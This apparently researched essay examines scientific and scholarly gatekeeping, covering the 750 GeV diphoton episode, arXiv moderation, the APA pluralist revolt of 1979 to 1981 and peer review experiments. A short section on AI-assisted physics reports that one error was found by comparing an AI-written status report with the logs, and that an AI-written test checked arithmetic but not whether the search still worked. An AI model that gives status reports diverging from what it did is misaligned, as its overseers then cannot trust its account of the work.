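In December 2015 theorists began proposing explanations for a particle that turned out not to exist. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at the LHC, had reported more pairs of photons than expected at a combined mass of about 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs boson. A new particle that decayed into two photons could produce such an excess. The ATLAS excess was 3.6 standard deviations above the background, and chance alone would produce one that large at a given mass about once in 6,000 tries. But ATLAS had searched many masses, and the probability of a chance excess that large at any of them was about 1 in 44. The CMS excess was 2.6 standard deviations, or less than 1.2 after the same correction. Particle physicists usually want 5 standard deviations before they announce a discovery.

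The first explanations appeared within days, and by the following summer there were about 500 papers. A bibliography in *The 750GeV diphoton excess* (2016) lists nine from the first days of January. Some authors proposed extra Higgs bosons, others supersymmetry or a link to dark matter, and *750 GeV Diphoton excess from E6 in F-theory GUTs* (2016) used a branch of string theory. A few were more cautious, and *The Significance of the 750 GeV Fluctuation* (2016) referred to the bump in its title as a fluctuation, meaning a chance event. On 5 August 2016 both teams reported that the bump had disappeared after they collected about four times as much new data.

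Many of these theories were consistent and agreed with earlier measurements. Consistency checks could show that a proposed particle was possible, but only more data could show whether the signal was real. A theorist who thinks a signal is probably noise may still publish an explanation in order to be first if it turns out to be real, so the number of papers doesn't show that theorists were gullible. The mistake didn't last, because everyone accepted the new data and theorists moved on. If they had gathered in the same way around an idea that no experiment could test, they would have had no comparable reason to stop.

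### How arXiv keeps out fringe physics

The 750 GeV papers spread quickly because physicists post their work on arXiv before any referee has seen it. arXiv does screen submissions, however. Since 2004, newcomers have generally needed an endorsement from an established author in the subject, who vouches that the work belongs there but not that it is correct. Volunteer moderators, helped by software, can then move a paper to another category or refuse it. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, told sociologists that the system flags papers on topics that physicists gave up on long ago, but denied that it blacklists particular authors.

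The sociologists Harry Collins, Andrew Bartlett and Luis Reyes-Galindo examined arXiv's decisions on physics papers from July 2014 to June 2015. Moderators rejected slightly less than 1% outright, according to *Automating the Horae* (Reyes-Galindo, 2016). That figure excludes papers moved to less prestigious categories. It also excludes people who never submitted because they couldn't find an endorser or expected a refusal, so it is weak evidence of how hard it is for an outsider to get in.

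Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo also studied fringe physicists, who have their own journals and conferences. They concluded that these physicists differ from mainstream ones less in their logic or mathematics than in their attitudes to the scientific community. Mainstream physicists expect to persuade their colleagues and usually accept some collective judgment, whereas many on the fringe value the individual's right to reject it. A policy maker can look for this difference without understanding the physics, so it is a practical way to decide whom to ignore. It is still only a proxy, because a lone outsider who was right might look much the same.

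Outsiders' papers can go largely unread even if arXiv accepts them. *Non-standard Models and the Sociology of Cosmology* (2013) complains that moderators move unorthodox papers from the main cosmology section to "general physics", which hardly anyone reads, and give stock replies when asked why. Because arXiv has no real competitor in physics, a paper that never appears there may get almost no attention. The complaint comes from a sympathiser with unorthodox cosmology, and the paper gives no count of good papers lost. Such a count would be hard to produce because someone would have to read the neglected papers. Yitang Zhang could overcome obscurity with a proof that any number theorist could check, but an unknown physicist with an untestable theory has no such way to persuade doubters.

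### Finding errors in AI-assisted physics

AI systems can now propose derivations and write simulations much faster than physicists can check them. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) points out that these systems need some signal of which proposals are sound, and that in ordinary written physics a human reviewer usually provides it. Errors are easier to find when people can check a problem's answer directly.

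The Thomson problem, for example, is to find the arrangement of a given number of electrons on the surface of a sphere that minimises their total energy. Anyone can test a proposed arrangement by adding up one divided by the distance for every pair of electrons and comparing the total with the lowest on record. *Certified Improvements to Best-Known Thomson-Problem Configurations with a Search Pipeline* (2026) describes a search that AI agents helped to build and run. In a set of 20 runs covering several numbers of electrons, only one beat an existing record, the one for 912 electrons.

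The researchers also list what went wrong. They found three of the errors through calibration or odd statistics in the logs, two through a deliberate test or an AI reviewer, and one by comparing an AI-written status report with the logs. They found none by reading the code. One of the AI's tests checked that the arithmetic was exact but not that the search still worked. The AI also predicted that a new version would be tens of times faster for the largest cases, but at 2,502 electrons it was 1.45 times faster.

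None of this casts doubt on the new record, because anyone can recalculate its energy. But when a search finds no improvement, the existing record may be unbeatable or the search program may be broken. The same family of models wrote both the search and the code that verified its results, so both could contain the same mistake. Dawid's no-alternatives argument faces a larger version of this difficulty, because the strength of the evidence from a failed search depends on how good the searcher is.

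Built-in checks help, but they can miss errors in the physics. *Towards Verifiable and Self-Correcting AI Physicists for Quantum Many-Body Simulations* (2026) describes PhysVEC, a team of AI agents that checks both whether a simulation's code runs and whether its physics makes sense. On 100 tasks from 21 published articles, PhysVEC outperformed the other methods tested. But the models sometimes failed to correct subtle mistakes in the Hamiltonian, the formula for a system's energy, even after several rounds of checking. A program with the wrong Hamiltonian can run without errors and produce accurate results for a different material than the one being studied.

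Some physicists hope to use formal proof to check AI-written derivations. According to *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026), the sensitive decisions would then arise when researchers translate claims and data into Lean, because sciences other than mathematics don't derive their theories from agreed axioms. For instance, Lean could confirm that e^(−βH) equals 1 whenever β or H is zero, but a physicist would still have to notice that this gives no reason to think the early universe was topological.

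## Philosophy: disputed standards and the contested elections of 1979 to 1981

Physicists who argued about string theory still agreed on many of the tests that a good theory should pass. Philosophers often agree on less. They usually agree on whether an argument contradicts itself or misquotes an opponent, but many disagree about which questions are worth asking and what would count as an answer. Some think a good paper should resemble a proof, while others prefer an essay or a close study of an old book. Most avoid the problem by working among people who share their taste. In December 1979, members of the American Philosophical Association (APA), the main professional body for philosophers in the United States, took a dispute of this kind to a vote.

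### Analytic philosophy and its rivals

Analytic philosophy grew out of the work of Gottlob Frege, Bertrand Russell, G. E. Moore and Ludwig Wittgenstein in the decades around 1900. Analytic philosophers tend to take up narrow questions, define their terms, use formal logic where it helps and publish short articles responding to other recent ones. Many feel closer to the sciences than to literature or history. An early group, the logical positivists, thought that a statement about the world has meaning only if some observation could count for or against it. Few analytic philosophers believe that now, and "analytic philosophy" describes a style more than a doctrine.

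Analytic philosophy's rivals in America had little else in common. Pragmatists such as William James and John Dewey judged ideas by the difference they made in practice. Phenomenologists described experience from the point of view of the person having it, and existentialists wrote about freedom, choice and death. Thomists developed the thought of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Many other philosophers worked mainly on the history of philosophy. By the late 1960s Americans were calling the schools popular in France and Germany "continental".

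Suppose four philosophers write about promises. The analytic philosopher proposes a rule for when a promise is binding and tests it against difficult cases. The pragmatist asks what a community gains from promising and how it could improve the practice. The phenomenologist describes what it is like to feel bound by one's word, and the historian explains why Kant cared so much about the subject. The analytic philosopher may find the other three papers vague, and the other three philosophers may find the analytic paper trivial. A referee could apply any of their standards carefully and consistently without showing that it was the right one.

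### How the analytic school gained control

At first, gatekeepers tried to keep analytic philosophers out. Verhaegh's *The Analytic Turn in American Philosophy* uses tenure files, budgets and letters to reconstruct how Princeton, Yale and Columbia made appointments between about 1940 and 1970. Senior professors there saw philosophy as one of the humanities and mostly hired people who agreed. John Herman Randall of Columbia was convinced that philosophical analysis would kill the subject.

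Yale refused tenure to Charles Stevenson, who held that moral statements mainly express attitudes. His opponents argued in 1945 that this theory lacked "thorough grounding in philosophy". Verhaegh also reports that less than ten years later, Princeton's philosophers listed Stevenson among the "first rate" candidates for a senior post. Yale's professors presumably thought they were defending quality, as Princeton's did later.

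Journals changed too, one of them very quickly. Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *On the emergence of American analytic philosophy*, classified the articles in *The Philosophical Review*, one of the three most influential philosophy journals in English, using a distinction drawn by the journal's own contributors. Speculative philosophers made broad claims about the universe and human nature, while critical philosophers, including the analytic ones, mostly examined others' claims or clarified existing scientific and common-sense beliefs. From 1944 to 1947, roughly 50% of the full-length papers were speculative, 30% critical and 20% historical. From 1950 to 1955, roughly 65% were analytic, 25% historical and only 10%, or nine papers, speculative.

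The change began with the issue of May 1948, which opened with a translation of a famous paper by Frege. Later that year the journal printed full-length papers on modern Indian philosophy, and it printed no more until at least 2015. Other journals did not change in the same way at the same time, so Katzav and Vaesen attribute the shift to editorial policy. The editors came from Cornell University's philosophy department, where people open to many approaches gave way during the 1940s to people who were not.

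The earlier editors' tolerance may have made the takeover easier. They gave critical philosophy about 30% of the space, but their successors gave speculative philosophy only about 10%. If tolerant and partisan editors take turns at a journal, the partisans' school does better over time, because tolerant editors give it more space than partisan editors give the other school.

Katzav and Vaesen did the classifying themselves, and editors can print only what authors send them. But authors seldom change what they write within a few months, so a gradual change of mind among philosophers does not easily explain such a fast shift. Katzav and Vaesen accept that good arguments also helped analytic philosophy spread, but their evidence shows that it could become dominant at this journal before those arguments had persuaded most of the field.

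Hiring changed more slowly. In the 1950s new chairmen at Princeton and Yale wanted what they called balance. When two senior professors neared retirement, Princeton chose a humanistic successor, Gregory Vlastos, who worked on ancient philosophy, and a scientific one, the logical positivist Carl Hempel. Vlastos became chairman in 1960 and promised the university president "true excellence". By 1969 the chairman was Donald Davidson, a leading analytic philosopher, who advised putting excellence before everything else, including balance.

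The meanings of "best" and "balanced" depended on who used them. Verhaegh points out that a Marxist, a phenomenologist and an analytic philosopher would name different people as the best in the country. Brand Blanshard, the Yale chairman, thought a balanced department should expose students to several schools in turn. Stuart Hampshire, Davidson's predecessor at Princeton, called his own department one of the best balanced because it had specialists in ethics, logic, aesthetics and most other subjects, though nearly all of these specialists were analytic philosophers.

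Departments that had chosen analytic philosophers early then had an advantage in the job market. American universities were growing rapidly, and few graduates knew modern logic, so those who did could choose between offers. Yale kept trying to balance the schools of philosophy and lost most of its analytic staff to competitors. In reputation surveys, it fell from second place in 1957 to seventh in 1969 and thirteenth in 1982, while Princeton rose from sixth to first and stayed there.

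These rankings are weaker evidence of quality than they look, because they record what philosophers think of one another's departments. If analytic philosophers fill more of the posts, analytic departments will rise even if nobody's work improves. Analytic philosophy did have one advantage that gatekeepers had not given it, which was that many students and junior staff preferred it while their professors were still hiring humanists. They may have recognised better work, or each generation may want something different from the last.

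### The New School and the Saturday Group

By the 1970s universities had stopped growing but were still producing doctorates, and non-analytic philosophers were competing for scarce jobs in a field run largely by analytic philosophers. The quarrel that followed centred on the APA's Eastern Division, the largest of its three regional divisions. Toledo (2018) describes it in detail in *A Rebelião Pluralista de 1979 na Associação Americana de Filosofia*.

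Toledo draws on three main sources. Bruce Wilshire, a philosopher who helped organise the revolt, later wrote an essay about it. Neil Gross, a sociologist, wrote a biography of Richard Rorty, the division's president in 1979, and quoted many of Rorty's letters. Thomas Lask reported on the meeting for *The New York Times* of 30 December 1979. Wilshire and Rorty were participants and Gross wrote decades later, so Lask was the only outside witness at the time.

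The trouble started with a review of graduate programmes in New York State, including the philosophy programme at the New School, a centre of continental philosophy. The department had only three tenured professors left in 1977, and the university had suspended its hiring and graduate admissions. The state asked a committee of mostly analytic philosophers to assess the programme, which could have lost its accreditation. Wilshire found it ironic that the case against the New School was that its curriculum was too specialised.

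Rorty, then a professor at Princeton, sat on that committee. After its review, he wrote to the New School that losing philosophy there would be a tragedy, because the department could connect Americans with exciting work in Germany. He later told Gross that the review had been a bad idea. Non-analytic philosophers had taken it as an attack by the analytic establishment, and in retrospect he agreed. His testimony carries some weight because he was criticising a body he had belonged to, but by then he had fallen out with many of his analytic colleagues.

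In January 1978 a few philosophers met one Saturday in Charles Sherover's apartment and began calling themselves the Saturday Group. They wanted to monitor who held the APA's offices and committee seats, which papers it accepted for its meetings, and who received research prizes. They also wrote to other philosophers about the New School and collected many signatures, which encouraged them to continue. At the division's meeting in Washington that December, more than 100 people came to a session they had called and formed the Committee for Pluralism in Philosophy.

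The division's members formally elected its officers at an annual business meeting, but in practice they approved candidates whom a nominating committee had chosen in private. Members could suggest names to the committee, and the pluralists proposed a motion requiring it to read these suggestions aloud in future, so that everyone could see whether it had followed them. Kurt Baier, the outgoing president, answered that the committee was duly elected and entitled to decide. The pluralists outnumbered their opponents in the room, and the motion passed.

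In 1979 Rorty sought a compromise. He wrote in March that the complaints were fair and that an analytic establishment had sometimes behaved tyrannically, though he put this down to complacency. He wanted philosophers from different traditions on the committee that chose papers, and a public statement admitting that recent meetings had favoured analytic work. But by November, after some of the division's officers had been furious when he raised the subject, he thought they were actively hostile to anyone who rejected analytic dominance. The intensity of the hostility shocked him, according to *Richard Rorty*, a piece in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that discusses Gross's biography.

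### The vote of December 1979

The division met next in New York. The nominating committee proposed Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, for vice-president, an office whose holder later becomes president. The committee then had to read out the members' suggestions, and none of the five most popular names was on its list of candidates.

In response, the pluralists nominated their own candidates from the floor, including John Smith of Yale, who worked on American pragmatism, for vice-president. Smith beat Grünbaum by 198 votes to 165. Some of the voters were graduate students, and people questioned their eligibility. Rorty adjourned the meeting, thought about it overnight and upheld the result, even though he had earlier supported a plan to forbid nominations from the floor.

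Removing ineligible voters would have changed the result only if at least 34 more of them had voted for Smith than for Grünbaum. But even with only eligible voters, the vote would have been a poor guide to what philosophers wanted. Wilshire estimated that about 2,000 members attended the annual meeting and only about 60 normally came to the business session. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 sided with the pluralists. If a third of those 600 and 12% of the rest had voted, the pluralists would have won by 200 to 168. A floor vote therefore partly measures how strongly members feel. The same is true of the members' suggestions, since an organised group can easily top a list to which few others contribute.

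The decision still did the nominating committee a good deal of damage. The committee could have argued that the suggestions came from an unrepresentative minority and still nominated one or two of the favourites. Leaving out all five gave members who had no interest in pragmatism or phenomenology a reason to think it wasn't listening to anybody.

### Postal ballots and Grünbaum's return

Some analytic philosophers were angry enough to consider going to court. The division's executive committee changed the rules so that members would vote by post, which would include the many who never came to business meetings. The analytic side expected most of these members to support it. Grünbaum stood again and beat the pluralists' candidate, William Barrett of New York University, whose books had introduced many Americans to existentialism.

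Accounts of the dates conflict. David Hoekema, reviewing Wilshire's essays in *Fashionable Nihilism* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, dates the floor revolt to December 1978, although he also calls it the 1979 coup. He became the APA's executive director in 1984 and knew the story from other people. Toledo dates only the motion about reading suggestions aloud to 1978. Lask's article supports Toledo's dating, because it describes the Committee for Pluralism criticising the division's leaders for two hours on Friday 28 December 1979 and planning to replace them.

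Hoekema may be the better guide to Grünbaum's victory. Toledo dates it to 1981, after the change to postal ballots, and says that the 1980 election was still held on the floor. Hoekema says the pluralists lost one year after their success, apparently also on the floor. Smith gave his presidential address in December 1981 and Grünbaum gave his in December 1982, which suggests that their elections were a year apart. Members who had stayed away from the meetings may have outvoted the activists if Grünbaum won by post, but if he won on the floor, analytic philosophers may just have turned up in greater numbers the second time.

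The pluralists remained active after the switch to postal voting. For about a decade, the Committee for Pluralism sent lists of recommended candidates, at first only to people who asked for them. It later bought the division's whole mailing list so that nobody could accuse it of secrecy. Its supporters included Hegelians, Marxists, feminists and pragmatists, who eventually argued with one another as fiercely as they had with the analytic establishment.

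### Expert standards or the taste of one school?

One explanation of these events is that a majority in a hotel ballroom overrode people who were better judges of philosophy. Brian Leiter takes a view close to this. He works on Nietzsche and produced the *Philosophical Gourmet Report*, which ranks graduate programmes by philosophers' opinions. In *Hoekema's Review of Wilshire*, a reply to the review of Wilshire's book, he denied that the pluralists had succeeded at anything except a "dilution in quality" at one of the APA's three annual meetings. He wrote that leading departments such as Princeton and Pittsburgh had begun to hire scholars of continental philosophy, but had hired none of the pluralists. On his account, the pluralists had failed because their work was poor, and they blamed analytic philosophy for their failure.

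The argument has some force. Members who vote for a president need not have read the candidates' work, and a first-year student's vote counts as much as that of someone who has refereed hundreds of papers. An expert committee exists partly to avoid this. But Leiter offered no measure of the quality of the meetings before and after the revolt. He also had a stake in the dispute, since pluralist departments did badly in his ranking and many pluralists had signed a protest against it. The pluralists accused the departments that declined to hire them of bias, so those departments' decisions aren't independent evidence against the charge.

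The other explanation is that analytic gatekeepers had mistaken membership of their own school for quality. In *The Eclipse and Rebirth of American Philosophical Pluralism*, Marsoobian describes the analytic approach of the 1950s and 1960s as neglecting its own history and confining philosophy to problems it had generated. If gatekeepers define good work as work on those problems, philosophers who think the problems are badly chosen cannot meet the standard, however able they are.

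The APA's programme committee reviewed papers without knowing who had written them, yet according to Toledo its choices seemed to favour a narrow range of methods and topics. Anonymous review would not have prevented this, because it hides an author's name and university, but a referee can recognise a phenomenologist from the first page. Still, a committee might choose mostly analytic papers because most submissions were analytic or because the analytic papers were better, and the programmes alone cannot show the reason.

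Rorty's presidential address at the 1979 meeting suggested why nobody could settle the matter from a neutral position. He argued that no general theory of knowledge can direct or assess inquiry from outside, and that philosophers should stop trying to provide one. In his view, people can only compare particular alternatives and discuss them with their colleagues. If he was right, a philosopher could not prove that analytic work was better by appealing to a standard above all the schools. But many analytic philosophers thought this was a bad argument, and the pluralists could not show otherwise by any standard their opponents accepted. This difficulty makes philosophy a possible case of what Nguyen calls a cognitive island.

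### Control of offices and control of hiring

The pluralists gained influence in only one part of the profession, so the aftermath might seem to be a test. After they won the 1978 motion on reading out suggestions, Ruth Barcan Marcus, a Yale logician and former president of the APA's Western Division, told them they could have the meetings and her side would keep the graduate programmes. Toledo thinks this is roughly what happened. Journals and the APA's committees became somewhat more open, but analytic philosophers still controlled doctoral training and appointments.

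A division president serves for a year and can influence committees and the programme of a meeting. A department that appoints a 35-year-old may keep that person for 30 years, and the person will train students and help choose later colleagues. Even a movement that starts winning appointments has to wait a long time for results. If pluralists held 10% of posts, one post in 30 fell vacant each year, and they won half of all the vacancies, they would hold only a little over a fifth of the posts after ten years.

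The pluralists' failure to change hiring does not show that their work was bad, since analytic departments would have hired the same people whether they were recognising quality or only their own style. A fair test would have given some of the excluded philosophers good posts and students, then asked people from neither school to assess what they produced. Nobody ran such a test, and assessors would have been hard to find because few philosophers belonged to neither school.

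Meetings offer slightly better evidence because their programmes did change. In Philosophy News' *The APA Now and Then*, a former secretary-treasurer of the Eastern Division recalls hearing that after the revolt, programme committee meetings had dragged on for hours and become quite hostile. By 2003, when he took the job, they were amicable and everyone agreed that programmes should include a variety of traditions. That would be surprising if half the committee thought the new papers were rubbish. But people who strongly objected may have stopped volunteering, and committee members can agree to share out sessions without admiring the papers.

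Hoekema went further and concluded that "the analytic establishment had capitulated, and the rebellion had succeeded". He pointed out that the APA's leaders had made its committees representative, that few graduate programmes were still exclusively analytic, and that the annual meeting of the Society for Phenomenology and Existential Philosophy had become one of the largest in the country. Leiter replied that this meeting drew about 300 people, perhaps a third of whom did not teach in philosophy departments, and that most of the philosophers came from fewer than 20 departments.

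Hoekema and Leiter are partly talking about different things. Leading departments did come to employ people who studied Hegel, Nietzsche and Heidegger, but those people usually wrote in an analytic style. If good work on these philosophers was possible, the earlier gatekeepers seem to have been wrong to largely ignore them as a subject. It is harder to say whether the gatekeepers were also wrong about style, because analytic philosophers still make most of the appointments at these departments, and they think the clearer style is a large part of what makes the newer work good.

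### Two other votes: 1970 and 1992

Outsiders may misread a contested election in a discipline as a dispute about ideas. In 1970 the nominating committee of the Linguistic Society of America put forward Martin Joos for president. The society's rules let any ten members nominate someone else, and a group of members nominated Dwight Bolinger, who won easily. No other official candidate for president was challenged in the society's first 96 years. *Crisis in the Linguistic Society of America* finds that personal and generational reasons mattered more than intellectual ones, although Noam Chomsky's followers were then displacing the older descriptive linguists, among whom Joos was prominent.

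The same caution applies to the philosophers, because a vote count does not show why people voted as they did. Some of the 198 people who voted for Smith may have liked him personally, disliked the nominating committee, or wanted open elections whoever won. Several pluralists told Lask that grants, publications and jobs were at stake as well as ideas. The linguists, however, had an easier way to challenge their committee. Ten members could nominate a candidate in writing before the election, so dissenters did not need to fill a room with supporters, and the society could learn that its official choice was unpopular without a dispute over who was entitled to vote.

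In 1992 the University of Cambridge held a ballot that was more directly about the quality of someone's work. The university had proposed an honorary degree for Jacques Derrida, a French philosopher who read texts closely to show that the distinctions they depend on break down, and objections from some Cambridge academics forced a vote. A group of philosophers from other universities wrote in a letter to *The Times* that Derrida's work "does not meet accepted standards of clarity and rigour". The signatories included Ruth Barcan Marcus and W. V. Quine of Harvard, one of the most influential analytic philosophers of the century.

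On 16 May the university voted for the degree by 336 to 204. The voters came from every subject, so many must have been chemists, historians or engineers who could not assess the philosophical arguments. The signatories doubted Derrida's work partly because its influence was mostly outside philosophy, in fields such as literature and film studies. A literary scholar could see that influence as evidence in his favour, since people in neighbouring fields had read the work and found it useful. Polanyi's account of science relies on researchers in neighbouring fields assessing one another's work, but it gives no rule for judging work that those researchers admire and most specialists reject.

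Much less was also at stake at Cambridge than opponents of Derrida's honorary degree feared. The degree gave him no post, students or vote on appointments, so Cambridge's philosophers could go on teaching and hiring as before, much as the American departments could after 1979.

### How far philosophers agree

Disputes between schools would matter less if philosophers in the dominant school had converged on answers to their questions. David Bourget and David Chalmers, who run the PhilPapers database of philosophical writing, tested this with surveys in 2009 and 2020. In 2009 they invited 1,972 philosophers at 99 leading departments to answer 30 questions, and 931 did. On each question, respondents could accept a view, lean towards it or give some other answer.

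About 82% accepted or leaned towards the view that the external world exists and that people can know about it. About 73% favoured atheism, and 59% thought that free will is compatible with every event having prior causes. The philosophers agreed much less about what makes an act right. About 26% said that it depends on duties or rules, 24% on consequences and 18% on the character of a virtuous person. The remaining 32% were undecided, combined these theories, rejected them all or gave some other answer. If one of the three theories is correct, at most 26% of these philosophers chose it.

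The 2020 survey went to a wider group of 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 replied, and the results were similar. About 80% still believed in a knowable external world, 59% thought free will was compatible with prior causes, and 67% favoured atheism. The high figure for the external world is not much of an achievement for the field, because nearly everyone outside philosophy believes in it too.

The surveys mostly asked which views are true, so their figures do not show that philosophers disagree as much about the quality of one another's work. A referee who rejects the conclusion of a paper on free will can still admire its argument and recommend the paper. Philosophers do this often enough to run journals and departments together. The pluralists and their opponents, however, disagreed about what good work looks like.

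Agreement within the 2009 group may also overstate agreement among philosophers in general. Bourget and Chalmers chose most of the 99 departments with the help of Leiter's *Philosophical Gourmet Report*, and they acknowledged that the group leaned heavily towards analytic philosophy. Philosophers whom those departments would not have hired had little chance of being counted, so a consensus in the survey could partly reflect earlier hiring decisions.

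Turning to specialists does not always help, because an outsider who defers to them can reach a different conclusion from one who defers to the profession as a whole. About seven in ten of the philosophers of religion in the 2009 survey accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15% of all respondents. The specialists may have studied arguments that their colleagues do not know well, or religious people may be more likely to enter the field.

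Bourget and Chalmers also asked philosophers to predict the results. Their guesses were quite inaccurate, so even career philosophers had a poor idea of what their colleagues believed.

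## How well judgment works when it is tested

Philosophers have no agreed answers to check a referee's decisions against. Other fields lack them for most papers too, but researchers have found indirect ways to test reviewers' judgment. They can ask two committees to assess the same work, plant errors in a paper and count how many the reviewers notice, or repeat published studies to see which results hold up. Agreement between committees does not prove that either is right, and a referee who misses a planted error may still be good at judging whether a paper matters.

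### Two committees, the same work

Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon reported an early test in *Science* in 1981. They took 150 proposals on which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had recently decided, 25 funded and 25 declined in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, and had new reviewers, about four per proposal, rate them again. They ranked each subject's 50 proposals twice, by the original reviewers' average ratings and by the new reviewers'. About 25% of the proposals were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Coin tosses would have moved 50%, so they concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the merits of the proposal and its author, and half on chance in which reviewers were chosen.

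Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this exaggerated the role of luck. NSF officials also read the reviewers' comments, and in economics they consulted a panel, so a proposal that changed halves might still have received the same decision. Harnad added that the 25% figure was only another way of expressing the correlations between the two sets of ratings, which ran from 0.60 to 0.66 (1 is perfect agreement). This seems right, because if ratings follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.66 implies that about 27% of proposals will change halves. Harnad suggested using more reviewers. Doubling their number would raise a correlation of 0.66 to about 0.80, but about 21% of proposals would still change halves.

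Two chairs of NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, ran a similar test on papers in 2014, having two separate committees judge the same 166 submissions (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). A larger version in 2021 used 882 papers and reviewers who did not know that a second committee existed (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

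| Test | Items judged twice | Split decisions | Expected if decisions were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF proposals, 1981 | 150 | about 25% | 50% |
| NeurIPS 2014 | 166 | 25.9% | 37.5% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 882 | 23.0% | 35.1% |

The committees agreed on most papers because they rejected most papers. In 2021, one committee accepted only 15% of the papers the other rejected, but it rejected 51% of the papers the other accepted, compared with 77% if both had chosen at random. In 2014, the rejection rate for papers the other committee accepted was also about half, though so few papers were accepted that the true rate could have been well above or below that.

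Committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021, one NeurIPS committee picked 29 papers for talks and the other picked 25, with three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues therefore warn that a more selective conference would also be more arbitrary.

When senior committee members saw the other committee's reviews of a paper the two committees had disagreed on, 48% of their responses described the paper as borderline, 45% supported their own committee's decision, and 7% supported the other's. In some cases, only one committee had noticed an incorrect proof, a flawed method or earlier work that was nearly the same. Authors may have added to the disagreement, since in 50 cases they replied only to the reviews of the higher-scoring copy.

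Submissions to NeurIPS increased more than fivefold between the two experiments, but its decisions did not become noticeably less consistent. The vicious circle that Bergstrom and Gross describe had not visibly begun. However, both experiments took place before AI systems could write whole papers.

### Whether scores predict anything

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly and still choose badly, for example if both accepted the papers with the most references. They therefore checked how many citations the 2014 submissions had seven years later. Among accepted papers, the reviewers' quality scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

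Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. But citations are a rough measure of quality, and a conference's approval may itself attract them. The accepted papers also had similar scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect. Reviewers' confidence in their assessments predicted citations better (with a correlation of 0.25) than their quality scores did, perhaps because clear papers make reviewers more confident and also attract more readers.

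Grant reviewers look better in a much larger sample. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded from 1980 to 2008. Projects with review scores one standard deviation worse received 15% fewer citations, even after Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions. But when researchers at UW–Madison simulated NIH review, they found no agreement between reviewers who scored the same proposals. These findings are compatible because the simulation used only 25 proposals, all of which had eventually won funding. Reviewers had few large differences to agree about, and such a small sample could miss a weak signal that is clear across 130,000 grants.

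### What rejection rates measure

A journal's high rejection rate may reflect disagreement in its field about what counts as adequate work, though journals often cite it as a sign of high standards. The sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton collected rates for 83 journals in 1967 and published them in 1971. History journals rejected 90% of submissions, philosophy journals 85%, sociology journals 78%, economics journals 69%, mathematics and statistics journals 50%, and physics journals 24%. Few people would conclude from this that historians had firmer standards than physicists. Zuckerman and Merton thought physicists agreed more about what was adequate, so authors could meet the standard before they submitted. Physics editors also tended to accept papers they were unsure about, while humanities editors tended to reject them.

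Disagreement between referees can by itself raise a journal's rejection rate. Suppose a journal publishes only papers that two referees both recommend, and each referee recommends half of what they read. If the referees always agree, the journal rejects 50% of submissions. If their opinions are unrelated, it rejects 75%, but the papers it publishes are no better.

The grant study complicates this explanation. Cole, Cole and Simon's two sets of reviewers agreed slightly more about economics proposals than about solid-state physics proposals, although economics journals rejected papers at nearly three times the rate of physics journals. Custom and limited space must therefore matter too. Later acceptance rates also vary widely. Bo-Christer Björk's 2019 literature survey put the average at around 35–40%, with higher rates at biomedical journals than at social science journals. At the top five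 economics journals, acceptance fell from about 15% in 1980 to 6% in 2012, as submissions rose and the journals published fewer articles. NeurIPS rejected about 74% of submissions in 2021, yet its committees agreed on only half of their acceptances. A rejection rate mostly shows how hard it is to get in, and finding out why requires testing the referees.

### Planted errors

Researchers can measure reviewers' accuracy more directly if they know what is wrong with a paper. Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted and, with its authors' permission, introduced eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned reports. The median reviewer commented on two of the weaknesses and none commented on more than five, according to the summary in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*; the full study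 appeared in 1998. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference.

Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger test in 2008, with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They used three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, according to results quoted by the economist Blattman. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, notes that at least 418 reviewers examined each paper, so these averages are unlikely to be due to chance.

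Some of Schroter's reviewers received training after reviewing the first paper, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but the training had only small effects. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

More than 60% of the reviewers noticed that the researchers had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, so they must have found the other eight major errors in the first paper only about a quarter of the time on average. At that rate, three independent reviewers would all miss a given error about 42% of the time.

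These experiments probably understate how many errors reviewers can find, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has little reason to list seven more. They also measured only missed errors. To learn how often reviewers object to things that are not wrong, the researchers would have had to send some reviewers a sound version of the same paper.

### Hoaxes

A hoax tests a journal's judgment with a paper that is bogus as a whole. In 1996 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, published an article in *Social Text*, a cultural studies journal, that called physical reality a social and linguistic construct and drew political lessons from quantum gravity. Any physicist would have noticed its scientific mistakes, but the journal did not use outside referees at the time, and its editors did not consult a physicist. Sokal later wrote that the publication itself proved little, except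 that the editors of one rather marginal journal had neglected their duty. He thought the article's genuine quotations from well-known theorists were better evidence about the field.

James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian (not the Paul Boghossian who chaired the committee on the humanities) tried a larger hoax in 2017 and 2018. They wrote 20 papers for refereed journals in what they called "grievance studies", which covered subjects such as gender, race and body weight. By the time journalists exposed the project, journals had accepted seven papers and published four. The hoaxers had given up on six, and the other seven were still in progress. One of the published papers reported invented observations of sexual behaviour among dogs in the parks of Portland, Oregon.

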